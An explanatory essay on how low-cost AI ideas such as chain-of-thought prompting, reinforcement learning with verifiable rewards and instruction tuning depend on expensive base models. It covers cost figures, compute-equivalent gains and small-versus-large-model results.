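# How cheap AI ideas depend on earlier spending on scale

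## Cheap ideas, expensive models and the question of timing

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Repeatedly picking a fragment, adding it to the end and running the program again can produce a paragraph, a proof or a working piece of software. ChatGPT and its competitors run on such models.

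Language models have improved partly because developers spend more money to train larger models on more text with more chips, and partly because of new ideas. Some of the most useful ideas cost very little to try, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, or rewarding it during training when its answer is correct. But the researchers who made these ideas famous tried them on models that had already cost a great deal to train, and there is a fair amount of evidence that the same ideas do little or nothing for small models.

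### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers start with a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), all initially random. They feed it text from web pages, books and code, and at each point the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

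The result is a base model. It has learned a lot of facts, grammar, arithmetic and programming, but all it does is continue text. If you type in a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web documents are lists of questions.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, fixes most of that. Developers continue training the model on a much smaller collection of requests with good responses, so that a helpful response becomes the likely continuation of a request. Next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In the older form, the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

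*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the conventional order. Real recipes are more complicated. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly available model from start to finish, trains the base model in three stages and adds a round of preference tuning between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The simpler description is enough for most purposes.

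Pretraining took about 96% of the chip time that DeepSeek spent on the final training of DeepSeek-V3, while all the training after the base model took less than 0.2%.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

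For comparison, the research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models in which a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly ten billion times as much.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown 5× per year since 2020. It has doubled about every five months and increased by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer, and bought better ones. Because the chips improved, training costs rose more slowly, at 3.5× per year.

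A researcher who had an idea in 2020 could test it on a model trained with roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model now. If the idea failed, it would have been hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the model was too weak for it.

### Getting the model to write out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing it examples or by asking for steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. The example includes the working, that two cans of three make six and five plus six is eleven, whereas such examples usually give only the question and the answer, 11.

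The model has to answer a question that follows the example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many are there now? The model wrongly answered 27 when the example included only the final answer. When the example also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. Only the prompt changed between the two attempts, while the model and its parameters stayed the same.

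Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all of their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-style maths word problems, the examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models in OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM families. Other researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often works without any examples.

### Rewarding correct answers

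Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own sampled answers, with a reward when a checker finds the answer correct. The checker replaces the model of human preferences in the reinforcement learning stage and is much simpler.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model asked to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them up and puts its final answer, 77, in a marked box. A short piece of code compares the boxed answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 because they match. Any other answer would have received 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on a few cases with known results. Nobody has to judge the reasoning or write a worked solution.

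The training loop is also short. It samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the parameters to make correct answers more probable, and repeats. Guo and colleagues ran this loop directly on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with no instruction tuning first. They sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Besides correctness, they rewarded only a fixed layout, with the reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses also grew much longer during training, with more checking and more second attempts, although nobody had shown it how to do either.

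They named this model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and then built a more polished one, DeepSeek-R1. People now call models trained this way "reasoning models". The first was OpenAI's o1, from September 2024.

### Why these ideas count as cheap, and as important

Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training, but it makes a model more expensive to run, because writing out the steps produces more text and each token takes computation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put the increase in running cost at about tenfold. They also estimated that, on many benchmarks, a model would have needed more than 9 times as much training compute to do as well without the idea. This multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain. By the estimate they cite, the computation for training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Nine times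 that is $450 million, while the prompt costs nothing up front. This comparison is crude because the 9 comes from other models, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one kind of test is not a gain on everything.

RLVR does need training, but in the first well-documented case it did not need much. DeepSeek priced its chips at an assumed rental of $2 per hour, for both DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 models that it built on the same base:

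| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending DeepSeek-V3 to long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Remaining work on R1 | 46,000 | $92,000 |

The two R1 rows add up to $294,000, about 5% of what the company spent on DeepSeek-V3. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, also reported that its reinforcement learning stage for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $530,000, a figure included in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

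None of these figures is the full cost of having the idea. Raschka points out in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that the total for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments. The R1 figures also leave out trial runs on a smaller model. Even if the true cost of R1 was several times higher, it would still be small compared with that of a frontier base model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models with their likely predecessors on maths and science tests. The gain was equivalent to using roughly ten times more pretraining compute, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to total training compute. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1× to 100× for Anthropic's models, and about half of the gain seems to come from letting the model write for longer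 when it answers. The best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has also risen faster, by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the companies were improving their data and much else at the same time.

RLVR's first large gain was cheap, but RLVR did not stay cheap, either. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" of training. He said it offered so much capability per dollar that developers gave it computation they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size that year, while reinforcement learning runs got a lot longer.

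### The puzzle

AI companies have plenty of money to spend looking for ideas. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips for AI, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The big developers also search for better methods systematically. An industry researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says they run so many experiments because they want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit to a long and costly run. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth a factor of 1.2 or so in compute, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10 (cited in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*).

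And yet small groups keep finding gains at the top of that range for little money. Nine people wrote the chain-of-thought paper. The DeepSeek-R1 paper credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct final answers are enough to produce long chains of reasoning. In pretraining, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model from Meta, with 2.8 million chip hours against Meta's 30.8 million, and on worse chips, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The chain-of-thought and R1 researchers already had access to large models. The nine worked at Google and could use PaLM, with its 540 billion parameters, and Wang and Guo had DeepSeek-V3. Still, once such a model exists, many people can afford to try things on it, as Davidson and colleagues point out about cheap enhancements in general.

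Oddly, the ideas weren't new. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained a model to write out its steps. Lambert remarks that updating a model based on whether its answer is correct is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and lists several attempts to do this with language models in 2022 and 2023. None of those attempts set off a rush like the one that followed o1 and R1.

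One explanation is that the ideas would have worked years earlier, but nobody tried them properly. The other is that they could not have worked much sooner because the models were not good enough. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Wei and colleagues saw benefits only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards. There is also a market argument, which has its critics, that companies with this much at stake would not have overlooked easy gains. The two explanations can both be partly right, even about a single idea, because a method might become workable in one year and then go unused for two more.

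If cheap ideas mostly depend on expensive models being built first, capabilities should roughly follow spending on compute, and progress should look fairly smooth. If large gains that nobody has noticed are already possible with existing models, someone could find several in quick succession, and capabilities could jump without new hardware.

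## What it means for an idea to depend on scale

People can mean four things when they say that an AI idea depends on scale. The idea might not work at all on models below some size. It might work at any size but help more as training compute grows. Its inventors might have applied it to an expensive model that someone else had already trained. Or researchers might be able to see its value only in large experiments. An idea can fit several of these descriptions, which is probably why people confuse them, but they have different implications for how early the idea could have been developed.

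### Four kinds of dependence

Chain-of-thought prompting is the usual example of an idea that works only above a threshold of model size. If Wei and colleagues are right that it helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, it would have been of little use in 2019, when the largest language models were far smaller. But a threshold holds only for a particular training recipe and task. A model of the same size with better training data might do better.

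The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is an example of a gain that grows with scale. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both and found that the Transformer's advantage increased with training compute. An idea like this would still have been useful earlier, when training runs used less compute, but the gain would have been smaller.

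DeepScaleR, a 2025 project, used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at maths. Its training took 3,800 chip hours and cost about $4,500, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), but the researchers started from a model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason. The $4,500 covers only the last step and doesn't show whether that step needed such an expensive starting model. Developers use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, in very expensive models, but it was useful without them, since it was already speeding up the training of much smaller networks in 2016.

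Some ideas show their value only in large experiments. One example is the rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the newer rule saves. It gives a factor of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹ and 7 at 10²³. A researcher who compared the two rules with a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have seen no difference.

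The formula assumes that the Chinchilla rule is exactly right. Small models were also only part of the reason for Kaplan's mistake. Later researchers found that the original work left some parameters out of the count and used a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, so more careful small experiments might have caught the problem.

Researchers can also detect a growing gain with little compute by measuring how the gap between two methods changes over a series of small runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight chips, though they ran them years after the field had switched to Transformers. Researchers often don't make this kind of comparison. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described looking for ideas that seem to work at small scale, testing those at medium scale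 and then running larger experiments. This saves a lot of computation, but it discards any idea that does badly at small scale and improves at larger scale.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have had that problem. The company first tried it on a 30-billion-parameter model, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the promising results gave the researchers the confidence to move to the 671-billion-parameter model. So although R1 itself needed an expensive base model, its developers could see that the method was worth pursuing on a much smaller one.

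### The gain as a function of compute

Davidson and colleagues express a compute-equivalent gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues make it a function of compute, f(C), so that it can change with scale. If the old method uses compute C, the new method needs C/f(C) to perform equally well. A gain of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more compute than the old one.

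To work out f(C), you need to know how each method improves with compute. Researchers usually measure this with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable, so they subtract a floor. For many methods, the remaining loss is close to a power law in training compute, written as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. Here a and b set the starting level, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls.

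The new method gets compute C/f(C), so the two methods match when

b · (C/f(C))^(−β) = a · C^(−α).

Rearranging gives

(C/f(C))^β = (b/a) · C^α,

then taking the β-th root gives

C/f(C) = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β),

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β).

If α = β, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is (a/b)^(1/β) at every scale, which makes it scale-invariant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods form parallel lines. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute.

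Suppose that α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, and that the gain is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The exponents look similar. Ten times more compute cuts the old method's loss above the floor by about 17% and the new method's by about 21%. But 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so the gain grows as C^0.2, and 100,000 times more compute makes it ten times as large:

| Compute for the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute for the new method to match it (FLOP) |
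|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²³ | 20 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Below about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new method is worse, so someone who tested it at 10¹⁶ would reasonably drop it. Someone who tested it at 10¹⁸ would call it a useful but modest improvement. Neither would have reason to expect a factor of 20 without measuring the slope.

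The gain also depends on which method's compute is quoted. It is 20 when the old method uses 10²³ FLOP. If a developer instead spends 10²³ FLOP on the new method, matching the resulting model with the old method would take about 42 times as much compute, because that old-method run uses more than 10²³ FLOP and the gain is larger at that scale. If the gain were the same at every scale, the two figures would be equal.

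Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so in their experiments the gain from switching to Transformers grew roughly as C^0.28. Forecasters often leave out this kind of growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats algorithmic progress as a constant multiplier on compute, for simplicity, when modeling how developers with small budgets might catch up with the frontier. It acknowledges that much of the measured progress raises the exponent instead.

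The function f(C) also helps distinguish thresholds from growing gains. A threshold is a point at which f(C) rises above 1, and in the worked example the growing gain produces one. But the threshold might be so low that the new method helps in every training run anyone would bother with. Conversely, a method might do nothing up to some scale and then give a constant factor of 3 above it. If the old method stops improving, no amount of compute will let it catch up, so f(C) is undefined beyond that point.

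### Dependent and independent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues sort ideas with a simpler test. They compare a new method with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. If the new method gives similar gains at both levels, they call it compute-independent. If it helps little or does harm at the baseline but helps a lot with more compute, they call it compute-dependent.

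The label refers to the scale at which people see an idea's full benefit, and the idea itself may well have come from a small experiment. Sanderson and colleagues also expect most benefits to emerge gradually, with no universal threshold. The definition is sensible, but it groups ideas that are useless on small models with ideas that are mildly useful on them. To judge whether an idea could have worked five years earlier, you need to know which kind it is.

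Their experiments show how hard that can be. They trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One method they tested was sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. The smaller model needed almost twice as much compute with sparse attention as without it (a gain of 0.515), while the larger one needed only slightly more (a gain of 0.964).

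That looks like a method approaching its threshold, but the experiment stopped before any crossing. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline 3.542, which should mean a gain above 1. The trend fits compute dependence, but I wouldn't use these figures to locate a threshold.

The gains from supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with model size. Layer normalisation, a better way of encoding token order and a faster implementation of attention gave a combined gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger one. They helped both models, which matters most for developers with little compute, but the gain fell by about half when the model doubled in size, so it wasn't independent of scale. The gain may have fallen partly because the models hadn't finished training. All the runs stopped after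 50,000 steps, and a full-size version needs about 600,000 to converge.

### Added cost and inherited cost

An idea's added cost is the cost of applying it to an existing model, and its inherited cost is the cost of making that model. DeepSeek's base model cost about $5.6 million, according to figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero added $202,000, so its inherited cost was about 28 times its added cost. For the finished R1, the inherited cost was about 19 times the added cost.

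Neither figure includes earlier experiments, so both are too low, the inherited one probably by more dollars. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on other work. The added figure omits experiments like those in *Olmo 3*, whose developers ran each stage of training after the base model several times to find good settings, partly because the theory of reinforcement learning for language models is less developed.

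Which cost matters depends on the question. A developer who already has a base model and is deciding whether to try reinforcement learning should look at the added cost, because the money for the base model is already spent. Whether the idea could have worked in 2020 also depends on the inherited cost of any model it can't work without, because someone would have had to pay that first.

Many ideas can share a base model, though, so you can't count its whole cost toward each of them. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the base model of GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

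A low added cost can also be temporary. Reinforcement learning was so cheap at first partly because developers had done so little of it. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. A developer could then use ten times more reinforcement learning and raise the total cost of training by only about a tenth. But in July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5.

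### A small model with an expensive teacher

Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify. The DeepSeek-R1 researchers trained six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples that came largely from DeepSeek's own larger models. The training needed only two or three passes through the examples.

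This idea depends on scale, even though the student has only 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nobody could have trained it this way before there was a model good enough to write its training examples. The compute used to train that teacher doesn't appear in the student's size or training compute, so f(C) is misleading if C covers only the student.

To judge when distillation could have worked, I think we have to count the cost of the teacher model. DeepScaleR's cost then includes its $4,500 run, the pretraining and distillation of the small model, and much of the cost of R1, the teacher. A small model that reasons well in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that someone could have made it in 2020.

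### What a tenfold gain measures

Epoch AI estimated indirectly that reasoning training was worth roughly ten times more pretraining compute. It first fitted an S-shaped curve to show how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute within a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then used the curve to find how much pretraining compute a conventional model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the amount used for the reasoning model's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9 for o1 compared with GPT-4o.

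This involves some guesswork, because companies don't always say which base model they used. The gain also depends on the test. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was four times as large on competition maths as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. At the high end, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pretraining run.

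A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, which is a more basic problem because reasoning models write much longer answers. Epoch AI credits half of the improvement to training and half to longer answers, based on a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode. But even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the half credited to training also comes from longer answers.

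Ord used the same data to plot scores against answer length. The reasoning model's scores rose steadily with length, and the older model was only slightly below the same line. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helped mostly by teaching the model to make good use of answers about 30 times as long. Users or developers have to pay for the extra length of every answer.

A cheap training method can be expensive overall if it makes answers much longer. Suppose a developer spends as much on answering questions as it did on training, and its answers then become 30 times as long. The extra running cost is 29 times the cost of training, while training a model with ten times the compute would have added only nine times that cost. This is an extreme case, because many questions don't need long answers and a larger model would also cost more to run.

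Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that the cost of running any particular capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. The reply also questions Ord's claim that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more computation per answer, because the claim relies on a few points from OpenAI's charts and better training methods could change the slope. But it accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs. I think Ord is right that the tenfold figure leaves out a large cost, and Epoch AI is right that this cost won't stay as large for any given task.

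You couldn't tell whether the gain depends on scale from even a perfect estimate of it for o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models started from frontier base models of about the same period, so the estimate covers only a small stretch of f(C). If the gain is 10 there, it could be 10 at every scale, it could have been 2 for much smaller models, or there could be no gain below some threshold.

The same problem affects measurements at low compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700. They add that a fuller account would have to allow for scale dependence, and that the factor for matching a much stronger model could be quite different. To find out whether the gain from reasoning training grows with compute,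 someone would need to apply the same recipe to base models trained with different amounts of compute and measure the gain for each.

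## Chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning on small and large models

Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment for chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. They tried their worked examples on models of different sizes within several families. The Google models were three sizes of PaLM, five of LaMDA (an earlier model for conversation) and one of UL2. The OpenAI models were Codex, a model for writing code, and four sizes of GPT-3 that already had some instruction tuning.

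These are some of their results on GSM8K, in percent of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
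| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored lower with written steps. Written steps roughly tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, as they did for the largest PaLM and GPT-3 models. The threshold for written steps to help PaLM was therefore somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, below the 100 billion that Wei and colleagues suggested.

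The threshold also varied with the task. On MultiArith, an older set of simpler multi-step problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the smallest PaLM's score from 4.2% to 15.8%, while the score of the LaMDA model of the same size fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. On problems that need only one operation, even the largest models gained nothing. GPT-3's score fell from 90.9% to 88.8%, and PaLM scored 94.1% with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

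Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. Some small models repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Even the medium-sized PaLM often misunderstood a question or left out a step. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter model converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

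A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then gave the model its own reasoning back and asked for the final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the largest PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which had gained a lot from worked examples, rose only from 7.0% to 10.5%, and the smallest rose from 2.1% to 2.4%.

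Kojima and colleagues also tried the phrase on MultiArith with many other models. No model with up to 13 billion parameters, including the largest version of GPT-2 from 2019, solved more than 4% of the problems with it. The original GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, improved from 3.3% to 19.0%. An early instruction-tuned version improved from 8.0% to 47.8%, and a later one from 17.7% to 78.7%. All three probably have 175 billion parameters, so the large differences between them must come from how OpenAI trained them.

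### When a chain of steps beats a direct answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it answers immediately, it must fit all the working into very few tokens. Writing out the steps lets it use each intermediate result in the next step. Extra tokens alone don't seem to help. When Wei and colleagues prompted the largest LaMDA to write a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out reasoning steps.

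Each written step is also an opportunity for a mistake. Suppose a problem takes k steps, and the model gets each one right with probability q, regardless of how the others went. The whole chain is then right with probability q^k. If the model would have answered correctly without steps with probability d, writing them out helps only if

q^k > d, or equivalently q > d^(1/k).

On four-step problems, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. If both could solve 10% by answering directly, writing out the steps would hurt the first model and help the second.

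We can apply this to the PaLM results. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so assume for simplicity that they all take four:

| PaLM model | Answer only | With written steps | Implied q | q needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The implied reliability of a step less than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the score with written steps rises 14-fold. The smallest model is just below break-even, so modestly better training might have made the prompt useful.

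The formula also explains why chain-of-thought prompting didn't help on one-step problems. With k = 1, it helps only if the written step is more reliable than the direct answer, which was already right more than 90% of the time.

Wei and colleagues removed arithmetic errors by having a calculator work out the equations that a model had written. On a collection of easier word problems, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, from 19.1% with written steps alone to 42.7%. The largest PaLM only went from 93.3% to 93.5%. Much of UL2's difficulty was therefore with arithmetic, which a calculator could fix without a larger model.

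The formula leaves out several complications. Some steps are harder than others, and a model that has misread the question will probably get several steps wrong together. A model can also divide a problem into more or fewer steps, or reach the right answer because two mistakes cancel out.

The most important omission is that a model can notice and correct an error. If a model with q = 0.9 fixes half of its mistakes, 95% of its steps end up right, and a four-step chain succeeds 81% of the time instead of 66%. A model that gets only half its steps right is probably also bad at checking them, so correction may help strong models more. The models of 2022 seldom rechecked their work, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do so during reinforcement learning.

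Actual results can be better or worse than the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, giving them only two-word examples. The largest PaLM model got about 99% right on two-word names, 95% on three-word names and 63% on four-word names. If it had been as accurate on each letter of the longer names, it would have got about 98% right on four words. The procedure it learned was apparently partly specific to two-word names.

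Newer models do better on long problems than the formula predicts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) found that accuracy with written steps barely fell as problems needed more steps, while the accuracy of direct answers fell steadily. One 7-billion-parameter model in the study solved 91% of GSM8K problems. If each problem takes four steps, the formula gives q = 0.977 and predicts about 95% accuracy on two-step problems and 83% on eight-step ones. A smaller drop suggests that the model was correcting itself, or that its errors depended more on misreading questions than on the number of steps.

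### Instruction tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) had already found a similar reversal for instruction tuning. They trained a base model from the LaMDA family on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. To find out whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they tested it on whole types of task left out of the training. The 137-billion-parameter version of the tuned model, called FLAN, beat the untuned GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

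They then repeated the training with about 40 tasks on five sizes of model. Tuning improved the performance of the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar types of task, but worsened that of the models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left over to learn how to follow new instructions. They didn't test this, and the result might also have depended on the choice of tasks or the amount of tuning.

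Later training methods removed most of the problem. In 2022 Google researchers tuned a family of models called Flan-T5 on about 1,800 tasks, including some with written reasoning, and improved even a model with 80 million parameters. They used a different type of base model from FLAN's, so the additional tasks may not fully explain the improvement. In the same year OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations and preferences from people instead of converted datasets. People preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This test was easier for a small model than FLAN's, because the training resembled the requests in the test.

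Small instruction-tuned models are now routine. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a study of reasoning errors, tests models including tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On non-programming tasks in Kurtulush's tests, fewer than 1% of responses from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were in the wrong format. Neither study compares these models with their untuned versions, so neither shows how much tuning helps, but the models can clearly follow instructions at sizes where the FLAN recipe did harm.

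### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. Chain-of-thought prompting is one of the best-known examples.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, object that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p. If the whole answer has to match, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 24% to 77%. The ability seems to appear from almost nothing, even though the share of correct digits improves steadily.

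Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a fairly smooth slope. When they used more test questions, even small models were right slightly more often than chance. They also examined a large collection of language tests and found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced a "sudden" ability in simple image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network got several images in a row right. They don't claim that real jumps never happen.

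Their formula has the same form as q^k, so the objection applies to the steep rise in PaLM's scores. In the table above, the implied reliability of each step rose from 0.45 to 0.74 to 0.87, which is much more gradual than the scores' rise from 4% to 30% to 57%. A researcher who had measured individual steps on small models might have predicted, before it happened, that written reasoning would become useful.

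But a change from harm to benefit is different from a sudden rise. Wei and colleagues compared two prompts on the same model, with the same questions and scoring. A logarithmic scale, or any other scale that keeps the scores in order, can change how large the difference looks but not which prompt did better. A different measure, such as partial credit for sensible steps, might change which did better, but the original comparison is the useful one for someone who wants the right answer.

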